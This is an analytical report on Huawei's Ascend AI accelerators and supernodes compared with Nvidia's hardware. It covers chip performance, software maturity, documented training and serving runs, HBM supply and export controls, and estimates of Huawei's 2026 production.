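The lag is shorter in memory bandwidth. Huawei projects 14.4 TB/s for the 970, well above Blackwell's 8 TB/s but below the 19.2 TB/s of the Rubin GPUs that Nvidia ships now. Huawei's plans depend on memory that Chinese manufacturers don't yet make. 陶 favours Huawei's approach, but he puts the gap at eight to ten years on some unspecified measures of single-chip performance.

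Epoch AI expects the lag to persist because of how the chips are made. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Rubin fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. To make the 970 four times as fast as the 950, Huawei would need a further 3.3-fold gain, mostly from putting more silicon in each package. The 950 has roughly 800 square millimetres of logic, so getting that whole gain from extra silicon would take about 2,700 square millimetres, more than three dies of the largest possible size. Better circuits could reduce the area needed, but larger dies have more defects, and one bad joint can ruin a whole package.

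TSMC also plans to enlarge its packages from 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, which it will try in phone chips first. Its first Ascend chip with stacked logic should arrive in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman, with stacked dies made on a much denser process, should arrive in 2028.

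### When a larger domain repays its cost

A larger domain helps most in decode, when the operator spreads a model's experts over many chips. The routed experts of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up about 1,580 GB of its 1.6 TB at 8 bits, based on the published parameter counts. When many people use the model at once, each step uses nearly every expert, so the chips have to read nearly all of those weights for each new token.

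In a cabinet of 64 Huawei 950DT chips, each chip would hold about 25 GB of experts and take 6.2 milliseconds to read them. If the experts were spread across 384 chips, each would hold 4.1 GB and take 1.0 milliseconds. In a Vera Rubin rack, each of the 72 GPUs would hold 22 GB and take 1.1 milliseconds. Huawei can therefore read the experts as quickly as Nvidia's newest rack by joining enough chips, but it needs more than five times as many chips and about three times the power.

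The same method doesn't make up for slow arithmetic. A 950DT at its full FP8 speed can do the experts' arithmetic for about 20 users in 1.0 milliseconds, while a Rubin GPU can do it for about 400 in 1.1 milliseconds. The 384 Huawei chips could serve about 8,000 users at this pace and the 72 Nvidia GPUs about 29,000. These estimates leave out attention, communication and the memory for caches.

If the operator assigns 96 users to each 950DT, as in Huawei's test of CloudMatrix, the experts' arithmetic takes at least 4.7 milliseconds. A group of 83 chips can read the weights in that time, and a larger group would not finish the experts' work any sooner. Groups of several hundred chips mainly help operators who want very fast answers and accept low output per chip.

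About 24 GB of V4-Pro's weights are used for every token. If the operator copies them onto every chip, a 950DT takes 6 milliseconds to read them, and a larger group doesn't shorten that time. Splitting them among neighbouring chips is faster but adds an all-reduce in every layer.

Epoch AI thinks the lower bandwidth between distant chips may matter little for expert traffic, because Huawei says 96% of the messages are only two bytes long. But CloudMatrix sends 7.5 KB each time it sends a token to an expert, so the two-byte messages can't be the tokens themselves, and the other 4% must carry nearly all the data.

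Shared caches are a weaker reason for a large domain. A 1 GB cache is enough for an 8,192-token text on DeepSeek-V3. A 950DT could receive it over its fast links in about 1.2 milliseconds, while a GPU in a Vera Rubin rack would need 5 milliseconds over the ordinary scale-out network. Both times are far shorter than the 1.4 seconds that one CloudMatrix chip takes to process an 8,192-token prompt from the beginning. Huawei measured a larger benefit on CloudMatrix, but it was comparing against the data-centre network, which gave each chip only about 6 GB/s.

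A large domain is a poor fit for work that sends data evenly between all chips. Huawei announced a link bandwidth of 1 TB/s for the 950DT, but as Epoch AI points out, this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. The data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Bisection bandwidth divided by the number of chips in one half of the network is 900 GB/s for the Blackwell rack, 392 GB/s for CloudMatrix, about 56 GB/s for an Atlas 950 wired like UB-Mesh and 17 GB/s for a full Ironwood pod. In the two largest networks, the Atlas 950 and Ironwood, software has to keep heavy traffic away from the middle, and an operator who can't arrange that is better off with a smaller domain.

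More chips also mean more failures. At the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, a job on 10,000 Rubin GPUs would stop about every five hours. Matching their peak FP8 speed would take about 190,000 950DTs, and a job on that many chips would stop every 16 minutes. In serving, a failed chip in a group of 384 can interrupt all the group's users unless the operator keeps duplicates of that chip's experts. Larger groups are also harder to assemble, and Nvidia already had trouble with leaks and faulty connections in racks of 72.

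### System design against chip quality

Huawei argues for large supernodes because, according to Xu, it has no access to advanced manufacturing processes and so decided to seek its breakthroughs in connecting chips. Huawei has three decades of experience with networks, and China has plenty of electricity. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data, so a network that shortens the wait is worth as much as a faster chip.

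In September 2026, according to 杨, Huawei said that training a model with 10 trillion parameters now takes a cluster of 100,000 chips, and that communication takes up more than 40% of the training time in clusters of conventional servers. In Huawei's simulation, a cluster built from supernodes of about 4,000 chips reached 2.75 times the utilisation of one built from eight-chip servers. If that held in practice, the network alone would speed up training more than a new generation of Huawei's chips, each of which is supposed to be twice as fast as the last.

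The two numbers are hard to reconcile. If communication takes 40% of training time, removing all of it makes training only 1.67 times as fast. A gain of 2.75 times requires communication to take at least 64%. That may be true of the model Huawei simulated, but there were no details in the speech. Eight-chip servers are also an easy baseline to beat. In the *CCL-Bench* simulation of a smaller job, domains of more than 32 chips added little, so Nvidia's 72-GPU rack would capture much of the same gain.

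Epoch AI accepts that Huawei competes best with large systems, and that good software could make a supernode of weak chips perform well on suitable work. But it argues that Nvidia can connect more chips too. Nvidia plans domains of 576 GPUs and possibly 1,152 with Feynman. It has had less reason to hurry because 72 strong GPUs can already keep most of the heavy traffic inside one rack. If Nvidia built a hierarchy of thousands of chips, it would face the same uneven bandwidth, extra optics and harder programming as Huawei. Epoch AI also finds too little evidence from production use to assume that Huawei's system design makes up for its weaker chips.

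Huawei's case is strongest for decode at low batch sizes, where memory bandwidth limits speed and the B300 is only twice as fast as the 950DT. It is much weaker for training and prefill. In FP8, the B300 is about five times as fast as the 950DT, and Rubin is at least 17 times as fast. If Nvidia's customers reach 40% utilisation, even a perfect network and perfect software would give Huawei only 2.5 times their utilisation, so it would have to make up the rest by building more chips.

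## What has been trained and served on Huawei's machines

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use them instead of Nvidia's GPUs after the success of its R1 model that January. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the newspaper's sources said no training run succeeded. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Ascend only for inference (running the finished model for users). Industry insiders blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and software that lagged behind Nvidia's.

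DeepSeek divided the work the same way for its next large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, writes that the model used Chinese chips only for inference. Other developers have since used Huawei's hardware for more than inference, but they have published much less about pre-training than about post-training and serving.

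### What CANN lacks beside CUDA

A model runs on an accelerator as a long series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Developers write kernels with CUDA for Nvidia's chips and with CANN for Huawei's. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, and programmers have since written fast CUDA kernels for nearly everything a language model does. When a developer invents a new kind of layer, its first kernels are usually written for CUDA, so Huawei's users have to wait for an Ascend version or write their own.

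*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes what this meant for a team training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. An Ascend kernel has two parts that must fit together. One runs on the CPU and decides how to cut the data into tiles and schedule the work, and the other runs on the Ascend chip. Engineers mostly choose the tiles by rules of thumb, and a rule that suits one chip or operation may produce a slow kernel for another. AI coding tools also help less than they do with CUDA, because little of the public code they learned from is for Ascend.

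When an operation has no purpose-built kernel, the software combines many general-purpose kernels to perform it. The team counted 206,503 kernel launches in one training step on the chips it profiled. Of these, 58% took less than 20 microseconds each and together made up 2.2% of the computing time. But every launch adds a fixed overhead, and most of these short kernels write their results to memory for the next one to read back. Converting numbers between formats took 40,063 launches and 6% of the computing time. SwiGLU, a simple function in the model's expert layers, took 5,376 launches. The team wrote a single kernel for it, which reduced the launches to 896 and made the function run 8.9 times as fast.

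The slowest kernel computed the training corrections for V4's sparse attention, in which the model processes each token using only a selection of the earlier ones. It took 17% of the computing time, but the chip's vector cores spent less than a tenth of that time on arithmetic and most of the rest moving data. The kernel fetched blocks of earlier text again for each token, even though neighbouring tokens nearly always select the same blocks.

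Huawei has been making Ascend easier to use with standard software. It contributed a plug-in system to vLLM so that new models can run on Ascend chips without a separate version of vLLM. Yu's trouble with DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggests that this doesn't always work. Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature than CUDA and expects Huawei's real performance to trail Nvidia's by more than the specifications suggest.

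### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or do particular tasks, and usually takes much less computing. In June 2026, a group that included Huawei and the Shenzhen institute announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*).

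The group updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, this takes the memory of 200 Huawei 910Cs before the chips store anything about the text they are processing. The project therefore had to solve many of the same memory and communication problems as pre-training.

With the publicly available training recipe, the chips reached a utilisation of only 11.67%. Communication took up about half of the time. Tensor and data parallelism took 25.2%, and pipeline parallelism took 19.2%, largely because some groups of chips were waiting for others. Sending tokens to their experts and back, which supernodes are supposed to speed up, took 7.6%, a share the Shenzhen team credits to the supernode's fast links. The team decided against DualPipe, DeepSeek's scheduling method for hiding expert traffic behind computation, because the time saved would not have justified the extra memory.

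Lack of memory caused much of the other traffic. Each of the 910C's two dies has only 64 GB, so a straightforward setup has to split every layer over four dies, which then exchange partial results. The engineers split the attention layers over two dies and stopped splitting individual experts. They moved the running history of corrections to the CPUs' main memory and loaded each piece while the chip worked on the previous one. They also had the chips compute the shared expert, which needs no routing, while waiting for the number of tokens each of the other experts would receive.

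The team then used an AI agent called AuraKernel to improve the kernels. The agent changes a kernel, compiles it, checks the results on a real chip and keeps the change if the kernel is correct and runs faster. It sped up the sparse-attention kernels by 9% to 24% and one normalisation kernel by 11.9 times. Together, these changes raised utilisation to 34.22%.

If the team measured utilisation against the 910C's BF16 peak, each chip delivered about 257 TFLOPS, compared with 88 before. An H100 at 40% utilisation delivers about 396. A customer who used the public recipe unchanged would have needed nearly three times as many chips for the same work.

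The team was training the model for operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling and transport planning. The training raised V4-Pro's average score on four tests in the field from 70.2% to 77.3%. However, the fine-tuning set contained only about 10,000 examples. Even at 10,000 tokens each, that is 100 million tokens, 1/330,000 of what DeepSeek used for pre-training. The project shows that 910Cs can train a model of this size at a reasonable speed, but not that tens of thousands of them can keep training for weeks.

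### Pre-training from scratch

In mid-June 2026, none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026). Two weeks later, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which it had pre-trained on Chinese chips. The table compares LongCat-2.0 with two other models pre-trained on Chinese chips.

| | Pangu Ultra MoE | LongCat-2.0 | Xing4.1-Preview |
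|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Huawei | Meituan | China Telecom |
| Release | May 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Parameters | 718 billion | 1.6 trillion | 285 billion |
| Active parameters | 39 billion | about 48 billion | about 17 billion |
| Chips | about 6,000 Ascend NPUs | about 50,000, maker not named | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs |
| Published utilisation | 30.0% | none | none |

Huawei's own model is the best documented. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how the company's researchers chose the model's dimensions by simulating how different versions would run on Ascend chips, instead of testing each one on real hardware. They claim performance comparable to DeepSeek-R1's. The report came out three months before the news of DeepSeek's failure, so Ascend chips could already train a large mixture-of-experts model by then, at least when Huawei's engineers designed the model around them.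 DeepSeek, a customer with its own designs, had a harder time.

*China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that China Telecom's engineers also worked with Huawei to adapt their model to the 910C, which is strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at vector operations. This and other changes made training 15% to 30% faster. The engineers used MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch, the framework most developers use.

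The details of Xing4.1-Preview come from press reports, not a technical paper, and they don't include the number of training tokens. In late November China Telecom broadcast the status of its training system live for three days, showing more than 8,000 Ascend cards at work. The broadcast is evidence of the number of chips but not of any particular level of performance. The run is plausible, since at 30% utilisation 8,192 910Cs could train a model with 17 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens in about 13 days.

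Chi and Xu also report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has confirmed that it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. They don't say whether the chips were Huawei's.

### How large LongCat-2.0's training run was

LongCat-2.0 is the largest of these models and the most important evidence about pre-training on Huawei's machines. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to the model card, *LongCat-2.0*. Its training compute, estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens, was about 10^25 operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24.

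The leading American companies don't publish how much computation they use to train their models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times as many as LongCat-2.0. Newer training runs could be larger. A group of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, a quarter of the number at OpenAI's site in Abilene, could repeat LongCat-2.0's pre-training in 28 hours at 40% utilisation in BF16. In 90 days, they could do nearly 80 times as much computation.

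Despite the smaller run, LongCat-2.0 was competitive with some American models of the time. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, Meituan reports a score of 59.5, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meituan measured its own model and took the other models' scores from their developers, so small differences mean little.

Meituan also writes that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days" and that the team never had to return to an earlier version of the model. That would be an improvement on DeepSeek's experience, since instability was one of the problems insiders blamed in 2025.

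The number of accelerator-days suggests that the chips ran slowly. If "millions" means at least two million, each accelerator averaged at most about 58 TFLOPS, or 8% of a 910C's peak in BF16. If Meituan counted each of the 910C's two dies as an accelerator, as Huawei's software does, the average is 16% of a die's peak. The estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic for long texts, so real utilisation was probably somewhat higher, but still closer to the 11.67% that the Shenzhen team started with than to the 34.22% it reached.

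### Which chips Meituan used

Meituan announced that it had trained and deployed the model on "AI ASIC superpods", but did not name the chip. An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work, which could describe products from several Chinese companies. But according to Shen, Meituan also wrote on the messaging service WeChat that it had used the Huawei Collective Communication Library to make training more stable. The library is the part of CANN that handles operations such as all-reduce, so its use strongly suggests that Meituan trained the model on Ascend chips.

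The cluster's layout also fits a CloudMatrix 384. i-SCOOP, a technology website, describes supernodes of up to 48 machines, with less than 80 GB of memory per chip and an RDMA network between supernodes. A CloudMatrix 384 has 48 nodes, and each die of its 910C chips has 64 GB.

Meituan could not have trained the model on Huawei's newest training chip, the Ascend 950DT. It opened a preview of the model to testers on 24 April 2026, according to GMT8 Press (2026), and Huawei had not planned to release the 950DT until the end of the year. The 950PR was in production from early 2026, too late for most of such a training run, and its slow memory makes it a poor choice for training.

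All this makes the 910C the most likely chip, but some articles say Meituan announced "50,000 Ascend 910Cs". xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, traces that figure to press reports and inference. GMT8 Press gives 50,000 to 60,000 cards, citing unnamed insiders. 50,000 whole 910Cs would fill 130 CloudMatrix supernodes, or 65 if the count refers to dies. Shen quotes Meituan as describing "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods", but this must mean tens of thousands of chips, because Huawei had deployed only about 1,000 910C supernodes by September.

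### Serving DeepSeek's users

The evidence for serving is much stronger, because Huawei's customers now run commercial services on its chips. Huawei had already published its own tests of DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384 in 2025.

On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its own services, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses to serve DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The release includes kernels, communication software and scheduling, which other companies can reuse instead of writing their own. The public version is for offline inference, meaning it processes prepared batches of requests (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise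 as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026). A company that wants to run a live service still has to build the rest.

DeepSeek also published figures from its live service on 950DT machines. The average prompt had about 98,000 tokens. For half of the requests, the first token arrived within 277 milliseconds. Each user then received about 138 tokens per second, or one every 7 milliseconds. In Huawei's 2025 tests, the strictest limit was 15 milliseconds per token.

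The time to the first token is surprisingly short. A 910C reached 5,655 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, and at that rate one chip would need 17 seconds for a prompt of that length. Many chips can share a prompt, and V4.1-Flash uses a more efficient form of attention, but DeepSeek's caches probably already held most of each prompt, as often happens with coding agents, which resend the conversation at every step. The figures also cover only two hours on one day, according to *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026).

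DeepSeek says that each Ascend card brought in 118 yuan ($17.60) per hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a 950DT would bring in its quoted price of about $37,300 in 88 days of continuous use, though few services are busy around the clock. This calculation uses revenue and leaves out the cost of the cabinet, network, electricity and staff.

In October DeepSeek had given a figure of $38 per GPU per hour, also at off-peak prices, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). If those were Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which DeepInfer supports, a 950DT earns 46% as much as a Blackwell. That is close to the 950DT's share of a B300's memory bandwidth (50%) and much higher than its share of the B300's peak FP4 speed (15%). The comparison is rough because the two figures are six weeks apart, and the prompts, models and share of cached text may have differed. Still,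 both figures come from one company using its own software, so they are a better guide to the hardware than most published comparisons.

### MiniMax M4 and the comparison with Nvidia's GB300

On 4 December the Shanghai company MiniMax released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active for each token. Eastmoney's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026) reports that each 950DT chip generated 1,589 tokens per second while each user received 100. Each chip was therefore serving about 16 users at once.

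MiniMax (2026) claims that this is three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1, a model from another Chinese company, on Nvidia's GB300. Downing (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4*, describes the result only as a match for rival models on the GB300. Neither claim shows that the 950DT is as fast as the GB300, because the two chips ran different models.

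MiniMax designed M4 to rely very little on the chip's memory. Its sparse attention uses about 0.2% of the stored data at each step, according to the company's founder, Yan Junjie. Its key-value cache per token is a quarter the size of the previous version's. MiniMax keeps most of the cache on solid-state drives (SSDs), which are much cheaper and slower than HBM. The model predicts which blocks of the cache the next layers will need, so the system can load them while the chip is working on the current layer.

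MiniMax says the new attention design made decoding eight times as fast. Yan said M4's overall efficiency improved 55 times in two months. Gains that large could easily hide a difference between two chips. A GB300 running M4 would also benefit from most of these changes, and it would generate about twice as many tokens per second as the 950DT if memory bandwidth were the limit on both chips.

An earlier result on Huawei's own hardware shows the same effect. Under a limit of 15 milliseconds per token, a 910C running DeepSeek-R1 generated 538 tokens per second. The 950DT running M4 generated three times as many, although M4 has more active parameters and each token took only 10 milliseconds. The 950DT has only 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C and a lower peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so most of the improvement must come from the model and the software.

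Software can make a large difference even when the model and the chip stay the same. SemiAnalysis tracked DeepSeek V4 on AMD's chips after its release and found that AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times as fast by day 26. A comparison made in the first week would have shown almost nothing about AMD's hardware. Comparing the 950DT with the GB300 would require running M4 on both, with the same prompts and a similar amount of tuning.

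It is also unclear how much memory the chips MiniMax used had. The company writes that the 950DT has half the HBM of the GB300, which has 288 GB. Half of that is 144 GB, the amount Huawei first announced, but the Atlas 950 on sale has 96 GB per chip. MiniMax may have received the larger version or quoted the announced figure.

M4's speed on Huawei's chips also helps MiniMax train its models. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed. Most of that work is inference, so chips that are good at serving can do it. MiniMax used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning, and credits the high throughput with making this practical. The company used chips from several makers at most stages, including pre-training, so M4 isn't evidence that Huawei's chips could have pre-trained it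 alone.

At an event in Shanghai on 6 December, Yan gave M4 a score of 50 out of 100. Chi and Xu report that he called limited computing power the biggest constraint in building it. MiniMax points specifically to the shortage of HBM in its description of the model.

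## How many supernodes China can build

Huawei can build supernodes only as fast as it can get chips, and in 2026 it hasn't had enough memory for those chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs this year, enough for 39 of the 8,192-chip supernodes that Eric Xu announced. Each of his planned SuperClusters would use 64. US export controls explain most of the shortage, although Beijing has also kept out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell.

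### What the export controls deny China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The most important equipment is for lithography, which prints circuits on silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and China can't buy them. SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies, uses older machines that work at 193 nanometres. To print finer details, it has to expose the same layer several times with different patterns, which slows production and makes errors more likely. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030, and thinks SMIC will get no further than a 5 nm-class process before then.

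The United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls in December 2024. Three companies dominate the HBM market (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States), and the rule stops them from selling the advanced types to China.

Huawei also can't openly order chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI says Huawei got around this in 2024 by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through another company. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should make such purchases harder. Chip manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise.

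The same rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, says it wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using chips in other countries remotely. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule gave data centres already over the limit 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

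### The H200s waiting in Hong Kong

Nvidia's H200 is the best accelerator that the US government has agreed to let China buy. President Trump said in 2025 that he would allow sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing applications one by one. It approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and put a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

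In July a US official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

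By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for import approval, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them to China in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to sell more. She gave no reason. Even at $20,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 H200s, far fewer than the reported number of Hong Kong chips. Either Nvidia didn't count most of those chips in that quarter's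 sales or there are fewer of them than reported.

If the 600,000 figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong would have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. At 141 GB each, they would also contain about 85 million GB of HBM, nearly three times as much as the year's 950DTs.

### Logic dies from SMIC

SMIC makes the 950's logic dies on N+3, a 7 nm-class process. If defects land at random, the share of dies that work falls exponentially with die area, as e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. At the 0.26 defects per square centimetre implied by Epoch AI's phone-chip example, about 35% of the 950's logic dies would work.

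A standard wafer holds about 140 of these dies, so roughly 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million chips of the 950 generation (both versions) in 2026, which would take about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month. At a 15% yield, it would take 8,300 a month. Some packages also fail during assembly, and Huawei's phone chips need wafers from SMIC too.

Epoch AI considers memory the tighter constraint for now, but SMIC's output could become the limit later. Epoch AI notes that Huawei could stretch its memory supply by pairing each gigabyte with more computing power, but this would take more logic per chip. Later Ascend generations are also likely to use larger dies or more of them.

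### Where the memory comes from

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the restrictions began. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, which at 16 GB per stack is 166 million GB. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Epoch AI also assumes that one package in five fails and its memory is lost. That leaves enough memory for 280,000 more 910Cs. Some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. Huawei could therefore make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would use up the stockpile.

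Most of the stockpile is HBM2E, an older type of memory whose stacks are too small and slow for the 950DT. Memory for that chip has to come from ongoing smuggling or from Chinese manufacturers.

Nobody outside the trade knows how much memory smugglers bring into China. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, converted the excess to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assumed that 80% of it went to Huawei. That would give Huawei enough memory for 80,000 950DTs in 2026, an estimate Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

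Reported prices suggest that this estimate may be too high. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) relays an investigation by The Information, in which a Shenzhen broker said that the price of one unit of HBM3E, a newer type, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits the old price but not the new one. The distributors may receive only a small part of what the final buyer pays. But if their prices rose too, the same revenue would represent less memory. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020.

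China's own HBM comes mainly from CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, and the much smaller XMC. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year. Only 20% to 30% of its output met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT must process two to four times as much silicon as SK Hynix for each working stack. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

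Epoch AI estimates CXMT and XMC's 2026 HBM output at enough for 240,000 950DTs. This is hard to reconcile with another report. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) said in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei doesn't say who makes the memory it ships. CXMT could have supplied HBM3, which would be fast enough for the 950DT, before it started on HBM3E. Still, Epoch AI's estimate may be too high, or more of the chips may contain foreign memory than it assumes.

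### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory can support. The table's last column converts them to H100 equivalents, using peak 8-bit speed for the 950 (0.51 of an H100) and 16-bit speed for the 910C (0.76).

| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | probably Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, from the stockpile | 430,000 | 327,000 |
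| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 868,000 |

Epoch AI's own median estimate for Huawei is slightly higher, at 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's computing power reaches 6% of Nvidia's. The year before, Huawei made about 800,000 chips and Nvidia sold 4.5 million.

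The total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. This match is weaker support than it seems, because 950PR chips make up half of the total and their number comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. If Huawei missed its 950PR target, both the total and the Journal's figure would be too high.

Estimates for the older chip, the Ascend 910C, differ. Cottier and Bye count 907,000 sold by the end of March 2026, nearly 300,000 more than Huawei had made by the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's model. To close that gap, Huawei would have had to use most of the year's supply in three months or have more foreign memory than the model assumes. Even 300,000 extra 910Cs would add only about 230,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

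### Chinese memory alone

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM, without the stockpile or smuggling. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's monthly wafer starts for HBM: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In the model, Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more. XMC adds a tenth of CXMT's volume, all of it for Huawei.

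The model allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it. Chips finished in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was still starting far fewer than 30,000 a month. This delay is one reason the 2026 figure is so low.

On these assumptions, the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM would provide about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and about 1% in 2028. That year, Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Even at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much computing power. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's to 3.2%.

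Between 2026 and 2028, the gap comes to depend less on the amount of memory and more on the computing power each company gets from it. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which multiply to a gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM but nine times as much computing power per gigabyte. More memory would then help Huawei less than it does today, because its chips would get so much less computing power from each gigabyte than Nvidia's.

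The 1% leaves out chips without HBM. If Huawei kept making 750,000 chips like the 950PR a year, they would add about 0.4 million H100-equivalents to the 1 million for 2028. The 1% also leaves out smuggling. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supply to it. Huawei would then reach about 11% of Nvidia's output, but the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, or about $440 billion at the price the Shenzhen broker quoted.

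### From chips to supernodes

The 320,000 950DTs would fill 312 of the 1,024-chip machines that Huawei now sells, or 61% of one SuperCluster. DeepSeek's planned cluster of at least 160,000 chips would take at least half of the year's output, leaving other buyers enough for about 156 machines at most.

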